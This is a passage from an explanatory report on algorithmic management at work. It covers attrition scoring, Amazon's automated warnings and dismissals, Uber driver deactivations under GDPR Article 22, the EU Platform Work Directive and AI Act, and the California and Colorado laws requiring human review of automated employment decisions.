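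Sydney Business Insights' *Predictive algorithms are no better at telling the future* describes the same mechanism in sales, where new hires who are predicted to perform well get more training and then perform better. Low expectations may also do damage without any formal decision. *Pygmalion in the Pipeline* proposes that managers' low expectations of minority recruits lead those recruits to see less of a future at the company and quit.

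Having a colleague learn the analyst's duties is a sensible way to plan for a replacement, since the analyst could also fall ill. But if the manager hands over his best project or leaves him out of next year's planning, he may conclude that she wants him gone. She can avoid singling him out by arranging cover for every job that would be hard to fill.

### Privacy and who should see the score

The best argument for these tools is that managers miss signs that someone may quit, particularly with quiet employees or large teams. In 2019, Kropp thought it was still somewhat unknown how well the predictions and remedies worked, but considered them better than a manager's guess. Totals across teams can also reveal causes that no single manager could fix, such as a pay band that has fallen behind the market.

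Employees may reasonably object to the data collection. IBM said in 2019 that its predictions did not use email, external social media or internal message boards. But according to Vanstraelen's earlier slides, another IBM project had identified resignations early from social media engagement. Other firms have studied email metadata, such as who writes to whom and how often, and found that people who quit had become less engaged up to six months earlier. Employees who suspect such monitoring may stop answering staff surveys honestly, and the employer would lose a more direct way to learn what is wrong. Early versions of a California bill would have banned employers from using software to predict workers' behaviour.

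An employer can't fully protect its staff by limiting its own use of predictions about who will quit. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) presents a model built on public data and suggests that recruiters use it to find people for vacant jobs. A competitor could therefore score people it has never had contact with.

Individual scores for the risk of quitting are safest with a small analytics team that has no part in promotions or layoffs. Managers usually help decide both, so they should receive a reason they can check and act on, such as "pay is 12% below market", but not the score. Employees should know that the system exists and what data it uses, and be able to correct mistakes in their records. Senior HR staff can work with totals for groups large enough to hide individuals.

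If most of one team has high scores for the risk of quitting, its manager may be the cause, and the analytics team should raise the matter with her superior before sending her anything. An employer may not need scores to arrange conversations with employees. Half an hour a year with each of 1,000 employees takes 500 hours, and because everyone has a meeting, nobody has to wonder why the manager asked to see them.

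## Amazon and Uber: dismissal by software and Europe's demand for a human decision

IBM's managers decided how to respond to the software's prediction, whereas at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore the software prepared the dismissals. In a September 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) reported the letter for The Verge in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate*. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process.

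Both statements can be true, because software can draft a dismissal without anyone's input and still let a supervisor cancel it. The dismissal then goes ahead unless the supervisor objects, as with the attendance software that sends its warning on Friday at five. How much control people had therefore depends on what supervisors knew and how often they objected.

### From the scanner to the termination notice

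Warehouse workers scan the packages they handle, so the software continuously records their pace. If a worker stopped scanning, the system counted "time off task" and generated an alert, according to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity*. Amazon also retrained workers who were in the slowest 5% and missing their target rate.

KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that a manager could stop a warning before it went out if the worker's explanation satisfied her. Otherwise the warning counted towards dismissal. According to the part of the letter quoted by the NZ Herald, two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within a rolling 12 months led to a termination notice.

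Suppose a worker receives warnings on 10 January, 2 March, 20 April, 15 July and 1 October, then a sixth on 5 January the following year. The system generates a termination notice. He would have kept his job if his last slow spell had come a week later, after the first warning had expired, or if a supervisor had cancelled the March warning because his scanner was faulty that week.

By January, his supervisor sees six warnings and may know nothing about the scanner, especially if someone else ran the March shift. Her power to cancel a warning is therefore most useful early, when the worker still seems to have little at stake. Cancelling a warning doesn't change the target rate, so she may get the same alert a week later.

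CBS News reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce there. Without knowing how many warnings and notices supervisors cancelled, nobody outside the company can tell whether their power to override the software was a real check or was hardly ever used.

The letter responded to a former worker's claim that Amazon had dismissed him for legally protected activity. A system that ran without supervisors helped the company's defence, because a supervisor with no say in the dismissal could not have retaliated. Amazon had the opposite interest in public, where it emphasised coaching and told reporters it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees. The worker withdrew his complaint, so the case did not settle which description was more accurate.

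### What happened at Amazon afterwards

Amazon said in 2019 that terminations had fallen over the previous two years, in Baltimore and elsewhere. In June 2021 it began averaging time off task over a longer period, so one bad afternoon was less likely to count against a worker. The change didn't give supervisors any more authority.

American regulators have concentrated on quotas. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and has banned quotas that keep workers from taking breaks. In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas. Federal law still doesn't require a person to decide dismissals, though California and Colorado now have rules on human review.

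European authorities have disagreed about the monitoring itself. In February 2023 a court in Hanover let Amazon continue measuring each worker's performance minute by minute at a German warehouse, overturning a ban by the regional data protection regulator. The court accepted that Amazon needed the data to run the warehouse and to give employees objective feedback. In December 2023 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, which the company contested. Among other measures, the CNIL objected to the recording of every interruption of ten minutes or more, which could force workers to justify each break.

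None of these cases depended on whether a human had decided on a dismissal. *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation* (Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak, 2023), written from within a Polish trade union, examines Amazon's productivity and quality quotas in Poland and the lawsuits over them, including the question of whether European data protection law requires human intervention. The clearest answers to that question so far come from cases involving drivers.

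### Uber's flags and its reviewers

Uber ended its relationship with four drivers by sending each a message that it had deactivated their account for fraud. The decision was final. Only one of the messages described what the driver had done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case.

Uber said that people had made these decisions. Its fraud software first applied dozens of rules to drivers' data. Two members of a risk team then examined each flagged case, and Uber's protocols required them to look at facts besides the software's output. The team worked in Kraków and had not spoken to three of the drivers.

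On paper, this was a stronger safeguard than Amazon's. Two people had to approve each deactivation, whereas a warning at Amazon went out unless one person stopped it. The drivers argued that the review was a formality and sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

### The tests in Article 22

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them seriously, as Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) sets out. A court applies it in stages:

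1. **Is the effect serious enough?** The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Losing a job or a driver's account qualifies. One warning for lateness may not, but a sixth warning that triggers dismissal probably would.
2. **Did software alone decide?** A person's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and has to consider the relevant facts.
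3. **Does an exception apply?** Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse.
4. **Are there safeguards?** An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

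The third stage affects when a person has to act. If an exception applies, software can dismiss someone first and a person can review the decision on request. Otherwise, a person has to examine the case before the dismissal.

Article 22 also covers decisions made by fixed rules. Amazon's count of six warnings involves no machine learning, but if the same system dismissed someone in Poland without meaningful review, Amazon could not defend the dismissal on the grounds that the rule is simple.

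### Which drivers won

Drivers at first lost most of the deactivation case against Uber, one of three cases that the Amsterdam District Court decided in March 2021. The judges accepted that Uber's risk team had been involved. But in a case against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, the court ordered the company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

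A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a separate group of drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But the court ruled by default because Uber had not appeared, so the ruling gives little guidance on how much human involvement is enough.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four deactivated drivers, holding that software alone had decided their cases. Uber had described its review procedure but had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown the reviewers' work to be much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which reviewers had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

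The remaining driver, plaintiff 3 in the case, lost. Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible that a person had actually decided. The interview mattered whether or not it changed the outcome, because it let him explain something that was not in the software's data, such as why he had taken a long detour.

This gives employers a useful test, although a conversation could also be a formality. A protocol for considering other facts shows only what the reviewer was supposed to do, so her record should show what she looked at besides the flag, what the person told her, and why that did or didn't change her mind.

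The number of reversals is also informative. Suppose reviewers examine 300 flagged drivers, the software is wrong about 5% of them, and the reviewers catch 40% of its errors. They should clear about six drivers, and the chance that they would clear none is about 1 in 430. A long run with no reversals therefore suggests that the software is much more accurate than assumed here or that the reviewers are catching very few of its errors.

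### What the drivers received

The appeal was largely about Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its consequences. Uber argued that disclosing its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade them. The court held that these risks didn't justify refusing altogether, and that Uber had wrongly rejected the three drivers' requests.

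In two other cases decided that day, drivers asked for explanations of decisions less serious than dismissal. Uber's drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings. Ola's drivers asked about ride allocation and two profiles of them, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three judgments, Metikoš (2023) concludes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests.

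Enforcing the deactivation ruling took longer. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, the required explanation. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The judge also questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*.

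### The €825 million fine

In 2020 a French human rights group made a different complaint to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824.99 million, a much larger penalty, for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about them.

The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". In the 2023 ruling, by contrast, Uber had a review team but could not show that the team's work mattered.

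Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. The company also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year of the period and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud.

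The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that no court has yet given a final judgment. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action for compensation for the drivers.

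Even if Uber wins a reduction, the case matters for temporary suspensions. The Dutch authority treated them as significant decisions in themselves, because drivers cannot earn while they are locked out. An employer therefore may not be safe in letting software block someone for two days while a person looks into the case.

### When the score is the decision

An employer could try to satisfy Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having a manager make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this approach in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender then refused her a loan.

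SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court disagreed and ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

The court wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender might be unable to give one. Job applicants face a similar problem when an employer and its software supplier each say the other is responsible, as in *Mobley*.

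Suppose a vendor scores couriers for fraud risk and a manager dismisses almost everyone who scores above 80. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor's score may be the decision, even though the manager signs each dismissal letter. The vendor would then have duties under Article 22.

The court didn't say how often a person must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the person or the software made the decisions. Suppose two managers each receive 100 fraud flags and dismiss 95 of the people flagged. One spends 20 seconds on each flag. The other checks the route, calls the courier and finds that 95 of the flags were right. Both agree with the software equally often, but only the second has a good argument that she made the decisions herself.

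In draft guidance from March 2025, described by PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority similarly states that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it. Biber, in a chapter on the Amsterdam rulings and SCHUFA, also argues that automated decision systems require meaningful human participation because they combine social and technical elements.

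These standards concern the quality of the process, so meeting them does not guarantee accurate decisions. In experiments, recruiters with full authority often followed biased tools or overruled good ones. An employer could meet the legal standard by having a manager interview everyone the software flags and still dismiss the wrong people.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives stronger protection to people who get work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. It also covers people who are genuinely self-employed, so a platform cannot avoid it by proving that its drivers are not employees.

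The directive also requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These rules matter for a reviewer who has her own target for cases closed per hour.

Workers get written reasons by the day a suspension or termination takes effect. They can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate them.

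Having a person decide first is most valuable when the software's flags are often wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relied on self-reports and may not represent all platform workers, but it gives a rough idea of how often algorithms wrongly deactivate workers.

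In the earlier hiring example, a reviewer who caught 40% of a tool's errors and reversed 3% of its correct outputs added more errors than they fixed, because the tool was wrong only 5% of the time. If 45 of every 100 drivers flagged were innocent, the same reviewer would spare 18 of them and let about two guilty drivers continue. An appeal could also clear the innocent drivers, but only after they had lost income.

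EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had put the directive into law and eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft.

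Because a directive binds governments, a driver generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company until there is a national law. In most of the EU, a deactivated driver therefore still has to rely mainly on Article 22 and show that humans were too little involved in the decision. The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but the fines don't restore drivers' accounts.

### The AI Act and its postponement

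The AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classifies most AI used to hire, evaluate, promote or dismiss people as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The employer using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

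Employers also have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They have to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, and tell people when one is used to help make decisions about them.

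These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment uses, as the National Law Review reported that month. Employers that prepared for the original date can still use the arrangements they made, but regulators can't yet enforce these particular duties.

The AI Act leaves two gaps that matter for dismissals. It requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision. A fully automated dismissal could therefore meet the Act's oversight requirement and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a program that issues a termination notice after six warnings may not legally count as AI.

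### What each rule asks of a line manager

The legal duties fall on the company, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber, not the reviewers in Kraków. But a company can comply only if its managers have enough time and authority.

| Rule | Who is protected | What the manager has to do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a serious automated decision | Examine the case before the decision takes effect, unless an exception applies, and be able to reject the software's output | In force since 2018 |
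| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Decide personally on restrictions, suspensions and terminations, and be able to explain them in writing | In national law on time in four countries |
| AI Act | People affected by high-risk AI | Understand the system's limits, watch for problems, and override or stop it when necessary | Applies to employment uses from 2 December 2027 |

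Article 22 is the main one of these rules that already applies. If software at a German warehouse recommends dismissing a picker for low productivity, his manager should open the underlying records, ask him what happened and check whether any earlier warnings were unjustified. If he says his scanner failed in March, she needs to be able to look that up and withdraw any warning it caused. She should also write down her reasons, because Uber lost partly for lack of evidence about what its reviewers had done.

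An employer that wants these to count as human decisions can't send her 40 of them on the last afternoon of the month.

### Where employers and unions disagree

The widest disagreement is about who should get these rights. The European Trade Union Confederation wants a further directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces, which would give a warehouse picker protections similar to a courier's. BusinessEurope, the main employers' confederation, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act already deal with the risks and that more rules would burden companies. The German government does not currently plan to extend the platform rules to other work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

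The unions have a good point about coverage. A picker and a courier can both lose their income because of a number generated by software, but only the courier will have an unconditional right to a human decision. However, many employees already have protections that couriers lack, such as notice periods and the right to challenge an unfair dismissal in court, so the overall gap in protection is smaller than the gap in the AI rules.

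National laws are another source of conflict. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law while adopting the directive. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell, who write for a law firm that represents employers, emphasise uncertainty about how each country will implement the directive. A platform that operates in ten countries may have to follow ten versions of the rules. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany, treats this national flexibility as a chance for governments to exceed the directive's minimum standards.

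Companies also want to act quickly. If someone seems to be using a stolen driver account to pick up passengers, waiting for a reviewer could be dangerous. The directive makes no general exception for such emergencies, so a platform needs someone on duty who can suspend the account within minutes. That is expensive for a small platform, but large ones already have staff who handle emergencies at night. The cost of this staffing is harder to justify for low ratings, where another day rarely matters and there is time to hear from the driver.

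In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, a company could then decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception easier to use, and more people would get human review only after they had lost their work.

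Finally, companies and drivers disagree about how much companies should explain. Uber's concern about helping fraudsters is reasonable if a driver asks for every rule and threshold in its software, but a driver usually needs much less to defend himself. If Uber tells him that it flagged a detour on 3 May, he can reply that the bridge was closed, and he still won't know how long a detour has to be to trigger a flag.

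## California and Colorado: laws that define human review

European courts have had to decide case by case how much a person must do before a dismissal counts as a human decision. In 2026 legislators in California and Colorado wrote their own tests into law. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

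The two laws differ mainly in when human review happens. In California, a person must check the tool's output before the employer disciplines or dismisses someone mainly because of it. In Colorado, the employer can act first, and a person reviews the decision later if the worker asks. Colorado defines the review more strictly, and its law also covers hiring and pay.

### What California requires before a dismissal

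SB 947 protects employees of private and public employers of any size. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement. A model that scores productivity clearly qualifies. A fixed rule like Amazon's count of six warnings is harder to classify because the law excludes databases and calculators. An employer and a dismissed worker could disagree over whether the rule is a database query or data analytics.

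The employer's duties depend on how much it relies on the tool. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on a tool to discipline or dismiss anyone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the tool, a term the law doesn't define, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the tool less than that, it doesn't need to have anyone check the output.

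The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the tool's output or with other relevant information. The law's examples are supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. One of these can be enough. Nobody has to speak to the employee, and the law sets no minimum time or training for the reviewer.

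If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The reviewer can therefore block the use of the output, but the employer can still dismiss the person on other grounds.

When the employer announces the decision, it has to tell the employee in a separate, plain-language notice that it relied primarily on a tool, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about him that the tool used, but he has no right to a second review.

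Some uses of AI are illegal even if a person checks them carefully. An employer may not use a tool to infer a protected characteristic such as religion or disability, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then penalise them. For example, it can't use software to predict who will support a union and then cut those people's shifts.

### How the bill became narrower

Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, the bill would have required employers to notify applicants and workers when using AI in workplace decisions, and would have banned some uses. In his veto message, Newsom shared the concern that these tools can harm workers, but objected to unfocused notice requirements that would apply even to harmless software. He also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy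 rules worked.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947 the following February in response to the veto, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). The final law requires a notice only after a tool has been the main basis for discipline or dismissal, which largely addresses Newsom's objection. But legislators also weakened parts of the bill that had little to do with notices. The middle column below combines several drafts from 2026, including a spring version described in the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 947*.

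| | Earlier drafts of SB 947 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| When a person has to check | The tool assisted the decision | The employer relied primarily on the tool |
| What the person has to do | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, if the employer wishes from the tool's own data |
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
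| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned if the employer intended to use the prediction in an employment decision | Banned only as a way of penalising people for exercising legal rights |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the only or main input | No specific limit |
| What workers can obtain | A copy of 12 months of their data | A description of their data |
| Who can go to court | Workers and public officials | Public officials |

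Dropping the ban on predicting behaviour matters most for software like IBM's. The ban in the next-to-last draft covered any system that predicts a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions". An employer deciding on a worker's raise or promotion could not have used a prediction that he would resign. The final law allows this unless the employer penalises him for exercising a legal right, for instance because the software predicts that he will take family leave.

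The same amendment removed the protection for independent contractors and the references to deactivating a worker's account. The law therefore gives a driver who works as a contractor no right to human review if an app locks him out.

Sen. Jerry McNerney argued for the bill by saying that employers increasingly use AI to save money and that a person should be able to prevent abuses. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from his office, describes the bill as requiring human verification whenever a tool assists a dismissal, but the final text requires it only when the employer relies primarily on the tool.

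The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026). In its own analysis, also titled *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that these tools can find hidden patterns and work at a scale people can't match, but considered them hazardous for life-changing decisions without proper oversight.

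Newsom's objection to the notices was a good one, because workers who receive one for every shift scheduler and routing program will probably ignore the one about their dismissal. The objection doesn't apply to an independent investigation, which an employer would have needed only for discipline and dismissals.

### Penalties and the union exemption

California's Labor Commissioner can investigate violations and issue citations, and public prosecutors can sue. Once they show that an employer used a tool to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the tool or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof helps workers considerably, because the employer has the records.

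The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 300 people without corroborating any of their scores would owe $150,000, if each dismissal counted as one violation. Other remedies could cost it more, because a court can award punitive damages and legal fees. The Labor Commissioner can also seek reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers.

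Workers depend on officials to take up their cases, and they may not know they have a case, because an employer that considers the score a secondary factor sends no notice. New York's audit law has the same weakness.

A union contract can replace the law entirely, but only if it waives the law in clear terms, sets out pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". A union might use this to negotiate something stronger, such as a right to be heard before dismissal. But the law doesn't specify how much protection the contract has to offer, so a weak union could give up the statutory review in exchange for very little protection. The law also exempts tools that an employer needs in order to meet federal requirements on aircraft development, defence or space.

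### California's separate privacy rules

Larger businesses in California will also have to follow privacy regulations on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the regulations cover businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million and some that handle a lot of personal data. They apply to hiring and employment decisions only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making.

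A tool falls outside the regulations if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. SB 947 has no comparable requirement that the person understand the tool.

If nobody meets this test, the business generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. A hiring tool can be exempt if the business uses it only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A business that sends the notice required by SB 947 must still follow these privacy rules.

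### Colorado's definition

Colorado's law replaces a 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination that never took effect. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), "meaningful human review" means review by someone the employer designates, who has authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
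- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the tool's output; and
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

The developer must supply much of that information. It has to tell employers about the tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and give them instructions for human review. It can withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the employer if it withholds information the employer needs for its own disclosures.

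Colorado's definition is better than California's because it deals with automation bias directly and requires the reviewer to have authority and knowledge, which researchers consider necessary for effective oversight. But employers have to provide this review only when a decision has gone against someone and that person asks for it, and even then only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act doesn't define that last phrase. An employer that has dismissed one person can hardly argue that spending half an hour on his file is too much work. But if 4,000 rejected applicants ask for a review, half an hour each adds up to 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. The exception is therefore likely to weaken applicants' rights more than employees' rights.

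People can also correct factual errors in the data, but the act doesn't require employers to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Someone whose file wrongly lists him as a night-shift worker can have that changed. If the software then gives him the same score, he has to use the human review to challenge it.

Colorado's act covers more software than California's law because it doesn't require machine learning or analytics. A program that processes personal data and classifies employees by a fixed rule can be covered. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a person are exempt, as are spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use AI. General-purpose chatbots are exempt only if nobody intends them for personnel decisions and their usage policy prohibits that use. A manager who asks a chatbot to choose whom to dismiss could therefore bring her employer under the act without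 the employer knowing.

Colorado's act covers decisions about access to a job, selection and pay, so it may not cover a written warning that affects none of these. California's law, by contrast, covers discipline of any kind.

Colorado's law also addresses the question of blame disputed in *Mobley*. If a tool leads to discrimination that violates state law, a court divides fault between the developer and the employer according to how much each contributed. A contract between them generally can't make either one cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts.

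### When a score is presumed to matter

The act applies only if the tool "materially influences" a decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An employer could easily argue that a manager saw the score but made up her own mind, and an employee would find it hard to prove otherwise.

Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, addressed this argument in rules he adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, describes the rules in detail. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone, and the employer reviews that output before or while making the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision.

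An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The evidence can include that she:

- independently reviewed substantial information besides the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out her own review; and
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer decided against the tool's output also counts.

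If a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores, the rules still presume that the scores influenced her, because she saw them. She can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of her review, but she can't if she simply hires the candidate with the highest score.

The Attorney General's August draft offered two standards for rebutting the presumption, and in the view of Byte Back (2026), employers would find the second easier to meet. According to Seyfarth, another law firm, both versions in that draft applied the presumption only if the output was consistent with the final decision. Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, an employer can use a decision against the output in its defence.

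The presumption is realistic, given how far biased recommendations swayed people in the American experiment. Putting the burden on the employer also makes sense, because only the employer can record what the manager read and how long she took.

Its effect on employers' behaviour is harder to predict. A manager whose decisions always match the tool may start overruling it so that her record looks less compliant, so an employer shouldn't set a target for disagreement. An assessment she wrote before seeing the score is better evidence of independent judgement, whether or not the two agree.

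An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the act's other duties for that decision, including the later human review. This is reasonable if the manager's first review was thorough. But the employer is the one who first judges whether it was, and if it decides that the act doesn't apply, the worker may never receive the explanation that would prompt him to ask for a review.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the law

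As of early December 2026, the rules are adopted but not yet final, according to Staney. The act still takes effect on 1 January, but a court order has paused enforcement.

The order comes from a lawsuit by xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, against Colorado's earlier AI law. The National Law Review reports that xAI and the Attorney General jointly asked for a stay, which a federal court granted on 27 April 2026, before the new act became law. Staney reports that enforcement will remain on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The new act dropped the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination that were central to xAI's case, so many of the company's claims may now be moot. Employers won't know when enforcement will start until the judge rules, and the Attorney General might still pursue decisions they made during the hold.

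Even without the stay, enforcement would probably start slowly. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's rules on notices, records and review. Until 2030, he must give an employer 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra full-time position. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and complying with the new act is no defence to such a suit.

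### What business and privacy groups wanted

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed parts of an October draft of the rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on its behalf that the draft went beyond the act and that the presumption of material influence should be narrower. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or a grace period, or staggered deadlines if neither was possible. It also complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost.

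Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups raised similar concerns about the timetable and about possible conflicts with existing laws. The Attorney General's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that a policy statement isn't binding and that the office had not explained what the phrase meant.

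The complaint about time is fair because an employer can't train reviewers or change its software in the few weeks between adoption of the rules and January. The stay reduces the immediate risk, but its end date depends on a judge, so a company can't plan around it.

The Chamber's objection to the presumption is weaker, because the act expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions about whether an output affected the outcome, and employers can rebut this one. The act does require an actual effect, and seeing a score doesn't prove there was one.

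The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted joint comments calling instead for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing in October. Their position reflects a problem that the Chamber's comments don't solve, which is that the act will rarely benefit the people it is meant to protect if employers can avoid it by asserting that a manager used her own judgement.

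### One dismissal under both laws

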